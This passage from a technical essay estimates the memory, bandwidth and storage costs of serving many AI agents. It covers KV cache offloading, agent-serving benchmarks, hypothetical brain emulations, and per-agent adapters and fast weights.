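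If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 percent, Erdil's formula gives about three tokens per step for a draft of four. In his model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost. It requires more arithmetic, though, because the large model also has to process the tokens it rejects.

Compressing the cache improves both capacity and speed. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) estimates what share of each step's time several Llama and Qwen models spend reading their caches. The share rises with batch size and context length until reading the cache takes most of the step. Compressing the caches four- or eightfold allows correspondingly more tokens before that happens.

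### How many agents real systems have served

The AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. It replays recorded coding tasks with requests of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, about 27,000 on average, and simulates the pauses while an agent's tools run. At launch, it used DeepSeek V4 Pro and three tiers of service:

| Tier | Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Longest wait for the first token, for 95% of requests |
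|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 100 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 300 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

For tier 1, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 GPU and 1.4 per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. That is about 4,100 agents for a GB300 rack and 11 for a server with eight H200s. The GB300 serves 41 times as many agents per GPU, but 24 times as many per megawatt (61,400 compared with 2,600), because it uses more power. NVIDIA's headline claim is "up to 20x" per megawatt, which the article's machine-written summary attributes to tier 3.

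Memory capacity cannot have been the limit on the GB300. At 27,000 tokens, a V4 Pro agent's cache takes about 0.14 GB, so 57.5 agents use about 8 GB of the GPU's 288 GB. Reading these caches 30 times a second would need less than 1 percent of the bandwidth, because attention is sparse. The limit more likely came from prefill, network delays and the software. Whenever a tool returns a result, the GPUs must process it before the agent can continue, and this prefill work competes with decoding for other agents.

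Many operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and send the finished cache from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) cites two systems, DistServe and Splitwise, that served two to seven times as many requests on time this way.

AgentX, the benchmark from SemiAnalysis, uses longer contexts, of up to a million tokens, and replays the coding sessions discussed in the previous section (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026, *AgentX*). More than 95 percent of the input comes from existing caches. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 processes 11,814 tokens a second at 107 tokens a second per user, while an H200 manages 70.

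Dividing 11,814 by 107 gives 110 agents per GPU, a serious overestimate because the 11,814 tokens include input. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* gives costs per total token, and these match the throughput figures only if those figures also count input. At the sessions' medians of 142,000 input and 444 output tokens per request, the model wrote only about 37 of the 11,814 tokens, enough for one agent writing at full speed on every three GPUs. This conversion is rough because it uses medians.

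The comparison with the H200 is also less reliable than the ratio of 169 suggests. A second chip comparison from SemiAnalysis gives the same 70 tokens a second for the H200 at about half the speed per user, so the figure may rest on very little data. Eight H200s also have only 1.1 TB of HBM, less than K3's weights would need at half a byte each, so the operator must spread the model over several servers with slower connections between them. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives the GB300 8,047 tokens a second at 50 tokens a second per user. This is lower than its result at 107 tokens a second per user, although it should be higher at the slower speed. SemiAnalysis repeats its tests continuously, so the pages probably reflect different software versions.

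MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, reports the number of simultaneous requests directly. It tests systems on coding sessions and office workflows, and in the longer ones the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA (2026) compares two November results for Kimi K3, both at a minimum of 50 tokens a second per user. The older system served 48 requests at once on 48 GB300 GPUs, while the newer one served 1,024 on 32 Rubin GPUs. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result is still provisional.

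| Benchmark | Model | Minimum speed | GPU | Agents per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPerf, tier 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 tokens/s | H200 | 1.4 |
| AgentPerf, tier 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 tokens/s | GB300 | 57.5 |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Kimi K3 | 50 tokens/s | GB300 | 1 |
| MLPerf Endpoints (provisional) | Kimi K3 | 50 tokens/s | Rubin | 32 |

The GB300 serves 57.5 agents in the first test and one in the second. In the second test, K3 has a larger cache than V4 Pro and reads all of it, the contexts are longer, and the required speed is higher. But the 48 GPUs had 13.8 TB of memory, and the caches for 48 agents would need only about 0.3 TB, even at 200,000 tokens each. Most of the HBM must have been empty or filled with caches for idle agents. A fast agent can therefore occupy a whole GPU while using very little of its memory, and later software could improve this result considerably.

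A GPU's total throughput falls sharply as the speed required per user rises, even when nothing else changes. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*, which uses fixed requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, a GB300 processes 10,203 tokens a second when each user gets 63. At 103 tokens a second per user, this falls to 1,685, and at 143 it falls to 731. Raising the speed per user from 63 to 143 tokens a second therefore takes about 14 times as many GPUs for the same total throughput.

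Some customers evidently think faster tokens are worth paying for. Erdil compared his model with the speeds and prices that companies offered, and the two matched best if a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth about eight times as much.

### Two estimates of the gain from Rubin

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents it as an alternative to comparing chips by arithmetic alone, one that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). With K3, such a request would take up about 7.7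 GB.

By this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. The H200 has about half the GB300's memory (141 GB) and three fifths of its bandwidth (4.8 TB/s), so most of the gain must come from other improvements, such as faster low-precision arithmetic and the links that let 72 GPUs work as one. The ratio varies widely between benchmarks. AgentPerf gives 41 for the same two chips, while SemiAnalysis's results for Kimi K2 with short, fixed requests give only 2.1 to 2.5 (for the B300, the same GPU in an ordinary server).

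The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for immature software or the quirks of each model. When Epoch compared it with measurements of K3 on the GB300, the real throughput was about half the modelled value. An estimate of how many agents a stock of chips could run should probably include a similar reduction.

The index predicts a gain of about 2.2 times per GPU from GB300 to Rubin. This fits the hardware, since Rubin has the same memory capacity and 2.4 times the bandwidth. NVIDIA claims a much larger gain of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The company measured this itself, using DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX workload, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

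The different units do not explain the gap and may widen it. In the MLPerf results, the Rubin system has 3.2 kilowatts per GPU and the GB300 system has 1.25. If Rubin served only 2.2 times as many agents per GPU with 2.5 times the power, it would serve slightly fewer agents per kilowatt than the GB300. NVIDIA's MLPerf comparison nevertheless shows an 11-fold gain per kilowatt at 50 tokens a second.

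Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of speed. Suppose users want 50 tokens a second, which allows 20 milliseconds per step. If reading the weights and waiting for the network take 18 milliseconds on the older system and 8 on the newer one, the older system has 2 milliseconds left to read caches and the newer one has 12. The newer system can also read 2.4 times as much per millisecond, so it can serve about 14 times as many agents. At a slightly higher target speed, the older system could serve none and the ratio would be infinite.

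The figure of "up to 30 times" is the most favourable point on such a curve, with NVIDIA's own software on both systems. The index's 2.2 is a better guide for an operator who wants to run as many slow agents as possible, because bandwidth then limits both chips in the same way. For fast agents, the gain may be ten times or more, if MLCommons confirms the MLPerf result.

### Weights on the chip

Some processors don't use HBM for the weights. A Groq chip has only about 230 MB of memory, but the memory is on the processor itself and delivers up to 80 TB per second, according to Erdil. The chip can read its entire memory about 350,000 times a second, so reading the weights is worthwhile even without a large batch. But each chip holds so little that DeepSeek V3 would need about 2,900 of them for its weights, and each agent with 7 GB of cache would need 30 more. An agent with V4.1 Flash's 89 MB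 of cache would need less than half a chip.

*Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) examines a similar approach on processors with gigabytes of on-chip cache, where a large batch competes with the rest of the model's data for space. Speed also increases less than bandwidth does, because network delays remain. Erdil found Groq's service two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based one, although each Groq chip had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. Koparkar lists a newer Groq chip in the Rubin platform, which would let an operator put weights in on-chip memory and leave the agents' caches in HBM.

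A manufacturer could go further and build the weights into the chip's circuits. W would then drop out of the bandwidth calculation, and a batch of one would use the hardware almost as efficiently as a batch of hundreds. Each agent would still need memory for its cache, and a new model would require new chips. Fixed circuits would not work for an emulation's synaptic state, because that state keeps changing.

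## Where can a waiting mind be kept, and what does it cost to wake it?

A running agent needs its cache in HBM, but agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish, a person to reply or another agent to report back. A waiting agent needs no processor, and its data can sit in slower memory. An operator can therefore keep far more agents than the hardware can run at once, and the same would be true of emulations.

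*Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured these waits in about 11,800 recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Depending on the collection of sessions, 44 to 72 percent of the waits lasted less than two seconds, but the longer ones made up 99 percent of all waiting time. In one collection, 11 percent of the main agents' steps ended in a wait of at least a minute, and the median length of those waits was three minutes.

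### Three ways to keep an agent

The operator can leave a waiting agent's cache in HBM, move it to DRAM or flash (which engineers call offloading), or delete it and keep only the text. The table compares these options for DeepSeek V3 with 100,000 tokens of context on a server with eight H200s.

| Where the agent waits | Data kept | Time to wake it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 7.0 GB | none |
| DRAM | 7.0 GB | 0.14 seconds |
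| Flash, over a fast storage network | 7.0 GB | 0.14 seconds |
| Flash or disk, over a slow connection | 7.0 GB | 2 to 14 seconds |
| Text only | 0.4 MB | 4 seconds or more |

The DRAM row uses the 51 GB/s that AMD (2026) measured between a server's main memory and one GPU. A fast storage link has about the same bandwidth, while *Compute Or Load KV Cache?* (2024) gives 0.5 to 4 GB/s for disks. The last row gives the prefill time. Passing 100,000 tokens through V3's 37 billion active weights takes 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes about 25 × 10¹⁵ more. Eight H200s would take four seconds for both steps at their peak rate, and perhaps twice as long in practice.

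Text is the smallest form of an agent, about 17,600 times smaller than this cache. Any server with the same weights can rebuild the agent from the text. But Denneman warns that in most deployments the text is only in the agent software's working memory, so a restart destroys the session. The operator also has to keep any files the agent was working on, which can take up far more room than the text.

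Deleting the cache makes sense if the wait is longer than a few minutes. With V3's weights loaded, eight H200s have room for 65 of these caches, so an idle one takes up 1/65 of the server's capacity for agents. Recomputing it occupies the whole server for four seconds. Keeping the cache and recomputing it use the same amount of server time when the wait lasts 65 × 4 = 260 seconds, a little over four minutes, or nearly nine if prefill runs at half the peak rate. This assumes that HBM limits the number of agents. If the operator has spare DRAM, moving the cache there uses less server time than keeping it in HBM or recomputing it.

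### When reloading beats recomputing

Reloading is faster than recomputing if:

cache size / bandwidth < prefill operations / compute rate

For the V3 agent, the connection must carry at least 7.0 GB in 4 seconds, or about 1.7 GB/s. DRAM is thirty times as fast as this, but a slow disk may not reach it.

In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) derived the same rule for the system that runs Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot. For a model like Llama 3 70B and a stored context of 8,192 tokens, they found that reloading the cache is faster than recomputing it above 6 GB/s on eight A800s and above 19 GB/s on eight H800s. These GPUs are the Chinese-market versions of the A100 and H100. The threshold is higher on the H800s because they recompute faster. Longer contexts lower the threshold because each token takes more work to recompute while its cache entry stays the same size. At 100,000 tokens, their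 formula gives about 2 GB/s for the A800s and 7 GB/s for the H800s.

An operator with a slow connection can also recompute part of the cache while loading the rest. *Compute or Load KV Cache?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the GPU recomputes the cache from the beginning of the text while the storage system loads it from the end, until the two meet. The early tokens take the least computation because they have the fewest tokens before them.

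Loading is only part of the delay. *Continuum* (2025) points out that an agent whose cache has left HBM has to queue for space there when it returns, even if DRAM still holds a copy. The *Continuum* system therefore keeps some caches in HBM for a set time, in case the agent comes back soon.

### The cache has to survive the wait

Reloading also requires that the cache is still there. While one agent waits, the server works for all the others, and their caches fill the DRAM and push out older ones. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientAgent*, estimate how much memory it takes to prevent this:

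memory needed ≈ (agents − 1) × average context × cache per token

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei tested this by replaying 4,427 model calls from coding agents, 16 at a time, on eight H20 GPUs. The contexts averaged 33,000 tokens, so the formula gives about 12 GB of DRAM per GPU.

| DRAM for caches, per GPU | Tokens recomputed | Time to finish all tasks |
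|---|---|---|
| none | 90 million | 212 minutes |
| 5.4 GB | 77 million | 209 minutes |
| 10.7 GB | 23.5 million | 161 minutes |
| 21.5 GB | 5.3 million | 128 minutes |

With 5.4 GB of DRAM, less than half the estimate, offloading had almost no benefit, even though reloading a token on this hardware was more than six times as fast as recomputing it. The server discarded 79 percent of the blocks it had written to DRAM before the agent's next call. With 10.7 GB, just below the estimate, the GPUs recomputed about three quarters fewer tokens than with no DRAM, and the tasks took 24 percent less time. Increasing DRAM beyond 21.5 GB brought little further gain.

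Shao and colleagues also found that offloading slowed down every run on H800s, by 8 to 87 percent. These GPUs can do nearly seven times as many operations as an H20 for each byte that arrives from DRAM, so recomputing a cache compares better with loading it. Lost caches may also be part of the explanation. On the server with two H800s, about the same share of tokens came from a cache with or without offloading, which suggests that many offloaded caches were lost before the agent needed them.

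Qin and colleagues report that in Kimi's production service, Mooncake handles 107 percent more requests than the previous system on H800s and 115 percent more on A800s. Mooncake pools the DRAM and flash of many servers, so a cache is more likely to survive. It also separates prefill from decode, so the gain can't be attributed to offloading alone.

Agent programs that shorten old messages also lose part of the cache. In Shao and colleagues' tests, shortening messages reduced the share of tokens found in the cache from 96.5 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *LMCache* that cutting old text can halve this share.

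### Results from vendors and researchers

LMCache is an open-source program that moves caches between HBM, DRAM and disks. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, report up to 15 times the throughput of existing tools on tasks such as answering repeated questions about the same documents.

Rana and colleagues used LMCache in their test of 4-bit caching at AMD, with 32 users at a time on two MI355X GPUs. They deliberately left too little HBM to hold all the caches and added 128 GB of DRAM. The next table compares 16-bit caches with caches stored mostly at 4 bits per number.

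| | 16-bit cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens found in HBM or DRAM | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Requests completed in 20 minutes | 189 | 385 |
| Wait for the first token, slowest 5% of requests | 140 seconds or more | 53 seconds or more |
| Time spent copying, share of the run | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The copying overlapped with computation, so it added even less delay than the last row suggests. Doubling the DRAM to 256 GB let the 16-bit version complete as many requests as the 4-bit one, but its slowest requests still took longer. Rana and colleagues note that the benefit fades when all the caches fit in HBM.

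AMD's test with Moonshot AI ran 128 coding sessions on Kimi K2.6 and regularly paused some to imitate users who leave and come back. When each server could use only its own DRAM, 58 percent of a returning session's tokens were still in a cache. The engineers then made a third of the DRAM available to other servers and loaded caches before the GPU needed them. The share for returning sessions rose to 72 percent. The longest 1 percent of waits had lasted at least 17.3 seconds, and that threshold fell to 5.4 seconds. Total throughput rose by only 7.7 percent. AMD puts the practical limit at a few terabytes of DRAM per server. Three terabytes would hold about 430 of the V3 caches, or about 6,000 of the smaller caches from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

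Both tests come from companies that sell or use the hardware. Even their baselines offloaded caches to DRAM, so the results only compare ways of offloading. Shao and colleagues compared offloading with no offloading and found that it took 40 percent less time. Their result is a better guide to the benefit of offloading, at least for a modest GPU with enough DRAM.

DRAM eventually runs out too, and DeepSeek keeps agents' caches on flash. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tasks from the company's training runs that average 157 turns. Each turn adds only 429 tokens to a context of about 33,000, so 98.7 percent of the tokens are already in storage. The GPUs spend much of their time waiting for caches, because each eight-GPU server has a single storage link of 50 GB/s. Usually only the prefill servers load caches, so the decode servers' links are mostly idle. The paper's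 system, also called DualPath, uses both sets of links, which raised throughput by up to 87 percent on DeepSeek's own system. DualPath ran 48,000 agents on 1,152 GPUs, or about 42 per GPU.

This test left out the time agents spend waiting for tools. If waiting makes each task take ten times as long, the GPUs can still finish the same number of tasks per hour, but ten times as many agents need storage at any moment. Wu and colleagues expect the storage to grow with the square of this factor because they assume the GPUs could also accept tasks faster. That estimate looks too high, since waiting does not reduce the computation each task needs.

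### Which agents to move

Moving a 7 GB cache to DRAM and back takes about 0.28 seconds. In one collection of Claude Code sessions that Xia and colleagues studied, the median wait was 0.09 seconds, so more than half the time the agent would be ready before its cache had left HBM. The operator would save almost as much memory by moving caches only during long waits, but nobody knows in advance how long a wait will be.

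Xia and colleagues' system, MORI, ranks agents by the fraction of their last five steps that they spent waiting, instead of predicting each wait. The agents with the lowest fractions stay in HBM, the next group goes to DRAM, and the rest keep only their text. This works because agents tend to alternate between bursts of quick actions and long pauses. A wait that has already lasted as long as the model's previous turn is 2.6 to 4.5 times as likely as an average wait to last another ten seconds.

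In tests with up to 120 agents, where every system used DRAM offloading, MORI produced on average 64 percent more output than the best competing system. With 20 agents and plenty of memory, it made almost no difference. In another test, the researchers replaced 60 percent of the HBM available for caches with the same amount of DRAM. MORI still produced 24 percent more than the best competitor did with the original amount of HBM. Much of the HBM in an ordinary system evidently holds the caches of idle agents.

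### Archived emulations

The operator can store a waiting agent as text alone because its weights never change and the GPU can rebuild its state by processing thousands of tokens of that text at once. An emulation's experiences change its synapses, and it has no transcript from which to rebuild them, so the operator has to store the synapses themselves.

The nearest equivalent would be an older saved state and a recording of everything the emulation had seen, heard and felt since. To catch up, the emulation would have to replay the recording in order, because each moment of brain activity depends on the one before. At the speed of a living brain, replaying a day's recording would take a day. The software would also have to repeat every calculation exactly, across hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Such a recording might help recover the last minute before a crash, but it could not replace an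 archive.

If the operator pauses the emulation at a quiet moment, the archive could probably leave out the short-term state, which a brain rebuilds within seconds. The most compact wiring list and synaptic strengths from the earlier estimates take up about 670 TB, a third of the 2,000 TB that a full description of the running emulation might need.

| What is stored | One copy | One million copies |
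|---|---|---|
| Agent, text only | 0.4 MB | 0.4 TB |
| Agent, DeepSeek V3 cache | 7 GB | 7,000 TB |
| Emulation, strengths only | 170 TB | 170 million TB |
| Emulation, compact strengths and wiring | 670 TB | 670 million TB |
| Emulation, full running state | 2,000 TB | 2 billion TB |

The texts of a million agents would fit on one solid-state drive. A million emulations at 170 TB each would need 1.7 million drives of 100 TB. The emulations could share one record of the wiring only if they were copies of the same person.

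The operator would also want backups. Xia and colleagues note that flash suffers uncorrectable errors far more often than DRAM with error correction. A server can recompute an agent's damaged cache from the text, but damage to an emulation's only archive is permanent. Keeping one backup of each doubles the storage.

Waking an emulation means loading all of it into HBM. A central store that delivers 1 TB/s would take 170 seconds to load 170 TB. The 591 GPUs that hold the emulation would need about 74 servers, and if each server had its own 50 GB/s storage link, they could load it in parallel in 46 seconds. If the data were already in the servers' DRAM, loading it at 51 GB/s per GPU would take less than 6 seconds. Loading a 2,000 TB emulation in parallel takes no longer if it is spread over proportionally more GPUs, because each GPU still loads 288 GB.

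The eight or so Rubin racks that hold a 170 TB emulation in HBM also have about 440 TB of DRAM. That DRAM could hold two more paused emulations, ready to wake within seconds.

### Taking turns

Several emulations could share the same GPUs by taking turns, as programs do on an ordinary computer. Before each turn, the operator has to save one emulation and load the next. For a 170 TB emulation on 591 GPUs, the last column of the next table gives the shortest turn that keeps the time lost to swapping at 10 percent.

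| Where the paused emulations are | Time to save one and load another | Shortest turn |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM in the same servers | 11 seconds | under 2 minutes |
| Flash, one link per server | 92 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Central store at 1 TB/s | 340 seconds | 51 minutes |

These times assume that flash can write as fast as it reads, which is optimistic, and that the software saves everything. Saving only the parts that changed would be faster and would wear out the flash more slowly.

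Suppose 24 emulations take turns running for one hour a day each, while the others are stored on flash. Swapping would take up about 2.5 percent of the time. But at the speeds estimated earlier for event-driven software on 591 GPUs, each emulation would experience only 3 to 8 minutes a day, and it might not answer a question until the next day. If each turn lasted one minute instead, swapping would take up 60 percent of the time.

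Time-sharing avoids the problem Hanson identified, that a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. An emulation that is on flash for 23 hours a day needs HBM for only one hour. This lets the same hardware support more minds, but it does not increase total thinking, and every swap reduces it. Time-sharing is useful for emulations that have only occasional work or are content to live slowly. Emulations with constant work would get more done if each stayed on its own GPUs.

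Swapping works worst within a single emulation. If the operator had too little HBM and had to load all 170 TB from DRAM for every step of one simulated millisecond, each step would take nearly 6 seconds. One simulated second would then take about 94 minutes, compared with 36 seconds when the whole emulation is in HBM.

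## What if each agent carried its own weights?

Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights because nothing an agent does changes them. An agent loses whatever it works out during a session unless somebody saves the text. An agent that learned lasting skills by changing its weights would need its own memory to hold those changes, as an emulation does. The amount of memory would depend on how many weights changed.

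### From shared to separate weights

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the layer dimensions needed to work this out for DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 97 percent of the model's 1.6 trillion weights belong to experts and take up half a byte each. If the others take up one byte each, the model needs about 830 GB. An agent that shares these weights and has only its own context of 100,000 tokens adds 0.5 GB.

The smallest lasting change is an adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the shared model for one user or copy. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with:

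W′ = W + AB

If W has h rows and d columns, A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The adapter therefore stores r × (h + d) numbers instead of h × d. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 128. One of V4 Pro's query matrices is 7,168 by 1,536, or 11 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 139,264 numbers, 1.3 percent as many. Adapting four of the main attention matrices in each of the 61 layers takes 104 million numbers, or 209 MB at two bytes each, as much memory as the cache for 42,000 tokens.

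Adapting the experts adds far more memory, 23 GB at the same rank, because each of the 384 experts in every layer needs its own A and B.

A third possibility is to let some of the model's own weights change as it reads. V4 Pro has one expert in each layer that processes every token. If each copy had its own version of that expert's last matrix, it would have to store 1.3 billion numbers across all layers, or 2.7 GB at 16 bits. Nobody has reported building this for V4 Pro, but smaller models use the same idea.

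In the extreme case, the agents share no weights. The next table shows how many copies fit in the 20.7 TB of memory in a 72-GPU rack. Each copy has a 100,000-token context, and in the first four rows the copies share one set of weights.

| What belongs to one copy | Memory per copy | Copies per rack | Private data read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 0.5 GB | 40,000 | 0.08 GB |
| Adapter for attention | 0.7 GB | 28,000 | 0.3 GB |
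| One changing matrix per layer | 3.2 GB | 6,200 | 2.8 GB |
| Adapter for attention and all experts | 24 GB | 840 | 0.65 GB |
| All weights, at DeepSeek's precision | 830 GB | 25 | 37 GB |
| All weights, at 16 bits | 3,200 GB | 6 | 98 GB |

The last row matters for a copy that keeps learning. Learning usually works by making tiny changes to the weights, and a 4-bit number is too coarse to record most of them.

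### Many adapters over one model

An operator can add AB to W once and run the result as an ordinary model. This costs no speed, but it produces a complete private copy of the weights. Two systems from 2023 avoided the duplication by keeping the terms apart. For an input x:

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

The GPU computes xW for all agents in one multiplication, then adds a small xAB for each. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the xAB terms cannot be included in that multiplication because each agent has a different A and B. They need their own GPU code.

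Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, tested such code on Llama 2 70B with eight A100 GPUs. Their system produced 441 to 446 tokens a second, regardless of how the requests were distributed among adapters. The vLLM software of the time reached 457 with the shared model alone, but only 21 to 25 when it had to treat each adapter as a separate model. Using different adapters therefore reduced throughput by at most 4 percent, while being unable to batch requests reduced it by about 95 percent.

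*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) serves thousands of adapters from one GPU by keeping them all in main memory and copying to the GPU only those used by the current batch. On a single A100 running Llama 7B, it completed 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When each adapter was instead merged into its own full copy of the model, the same GPU completed 2.04 requests a second with five copies and did not have enough memory for 100. Throughput in *S-LoRA* stopped falling at around 100 adapters, because the number of requests that fit in a batch limits how many adapters it can use.

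Those small losses came from small batches or short requests. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a batch of 256 requests on Llama 3.2 3B. Going from 8 different adapters to 128 lengthened each decoding step from 22 to 49 milliseconds, which more than halves every agent's speed. Part of the delay is waste, because the standard software prepares enough blocks of GPU work to run the whole batch through each adapter. An adapter with ten requests gets sixteen blocks when it needs one. Preparing only enough blocks per adapter for the one with the most requests cut the time spent on adapters by 28 percent.

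LoRazor achieves its full gain, up to three times as many requests, only by also dropping an agent's adapter partway through its answer. The cache preserves some of the adapter's influence, since the adapter was active when the model read the context. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. On medical questions, dropping the adapter after one token lowered Llama's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but accuracy fell more in mathematics and science. It might fall further still for an agent whose adapter held months of experience, which Li and colleagues did not test.

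Adapters of different ranks also slow each other down when they share a batch. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes commercial services with hundreds of adapters on one model. Its method of moving adapters between GPUs achieved up to twice the throughput on recorded production traffic, or needed up to 50% fewer GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to serve this way because their adapters can be much larger. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 GB for Llama 3 8B but 6.18 GB for Qwen3 30B, a tenth of the size of that model. A hundred gigabytes holds 474 of the Llama adapters but only 16 of the Qwen3 ones. When too few adapters fit in GPU memory, requests queue for space. In one test with 256 adapters, the slowest 5 percent of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for their first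 token.

InfiniLoRA puts the adapters on separate GPUs. The main GPUs send each layer's inputs to them, continue the shared computation, and add the adapters' results when they return. The system handled 3.05 times as many requests within its time limits as earlier systems did, though this figure is an average in the abstract and a maximum in the introduction. The gain comes from storing each adapter once for many copies of the shared weights, which lets the operator add memory for adapters separately.

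### Weights that change during use

An adapter normally stays fixed while the model runs. In test-time training, the model also learns from the text it is reading, and the weights that change are called fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) places this method in the same family as linear attention, the type of layer that gives each Kimi K3 agent its 434 MB of fixed-size tables. Each agent running on this widely used model therefore already has a private memory that learns. The operator could make the learning last just by saving the tables after the session, though older information in them fades.

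*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) adapts existing models instead of designing new ones. Besides attention, each layer has a block that uses three matrices to expand a token's representation, filter it and project it back to its original size. The method freezes the first two matrices and updates the last. The model processes a chunk of text with the current version of that matrix, then corrects the matrix before the next chunk. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), the correction rule is tied to predicting the next token, and GPUs can compute it with large multiplications, which they do well. *Select-TTT* makes the updates selective, depending on the query.

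Applying this method to every expert in V4 Pro would take more memory per copy than the whole released model. The experts' last matrices make up a third of the expert weights and would take about 1,000 GB per copy at 16 bits.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) replaces most of the cache with fast weights. The model keeps training on its context by predicting each next token, which stores the information in the weights. Its speed does not depend on the length of the context, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100. Its predictions kept pace with full attention's as the context grew, while those of other fixed-size methods fell behind. But full attention is no longer a strong baseline for memory use. V4 Pro's cache would be smaller than the hypothetical 2.7 GB of fast weights until the context reached about 540,000 tokens.

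*Titans* (2025) adds a separate memory network to a model that otherwise attends only to recent text. The network stores information in its own weights while the model runs, and surprising events change it most. Each copy of the model needs its own memory network, but all copies can share the attention layers. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the *Titans* results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

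*Nested Learning* (2025) presents an architecture, Hope, in which different parts of the memory change at different rates. The paper reports that Hope did better than its rivals at continual learning. An operator could share the parts that rarely change among copies and store the fast-changing parts separately for each copy. The paper also treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to give up old information to make room for new.

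Cartridges, a method that Stanford University researchers introduced in 2025, trains a small KV cache and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It generates practice conversations about a body of text and adjusts the cache until the model answers as if the whole text were in its context. The researchers reported the same quality as with the full text in context, using about 39 times less memory. Batching works as usual, and agents that need the same text can share a cache.

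With fast weights, batching is more complicated because one agent may be changing its weights while another is only using its own. In *RW-TTT*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) sort the steps into reads and writes, batch those of the same kind, and save each change only to the agent that made it. They tested this on one GPU with a model of 4 billion weights.

| Method | Agents | Total tokens per second |
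|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 8 | 30 |
| Three separate copies of the model | 3 | 80 |
| RW-TTT | 8 | 275 |
| RW-TTT, all agents updating together | 8 | 175 |

Test scores stayed practically the same. Each agent changed its weights only once every 128 tokens, so fewer than 1 percent of the steps in the main test were writes. Yang and colleagues only compared different ways of running the same learning model, so their results can't be used to work out how much faster a model with frozen weights would be.

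Memory limited the number of agents. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the GPU could hold seven agents but not eight. Even with the short prompts of the main test, it used about 36 GB. The shared weights took up about 8 GB of this. The rest went to fast weights, cache and working space, at about 3.5 GB per agent, which is nearly half the size of the model.

Fast weights also use a lot of memory bandwidth, because the GPUs must read each agent's own matrices from memory for every token. If 6,200 V4 Pro agents with changing matrices filled a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each could get at most 32 tokens a second. By the same calculation, the 40,000 agents with only a context could each get up to 137.

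### When nothing is shared

If each agent has fully private weights, the number of copies is M / S, as it is for emulations. A rack holds 25 copies of V4 Pro instead of 40,000. A 170 TB emulation would still be about 200 times as large as one of these copies, compared with 340,000 times as large as an agent with only a context.

Agents with private weights also can't be batched together. To produce one token, a private copy reads 37 GB of its own weights. A thousand agents sharing weights would read at most 830 GB to produce one token each, or 0.83 GB per agent, about 45 times less. A private copy spread over three Blackwell Ultra GPUs could still produce about 650 tokens a second at peak bandwidth, because each token uses only a few experts. But the whole rack could produce at most 15,600 tokens a second, and most of its arithmetic capacity would be idle.

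An operator could use copy-on-write, as in the emulation case, and store only the difference between each copy and the original. If one bit per weight were enough, each difference would take 200 GB and a rack would hold 99 copies. The GPU would still have to read each difference separately.

A copy with its own weights can also serve more than one session. If it splits into a hundred sub-agents, they share the retrained weights and can be batched together. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which studies models for customer support, notes that a company running N fully retrained specialists needs about N times the memory for weights, but not necessarily N times the total hardware, because that also depends on traffic and on which models are loaded. Retraining can take fairly little compute. In that study, retraining a model with 32 billion weights on four tasks took 13 hours on eight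 H200s.

### Hinton's argument about pooled learning

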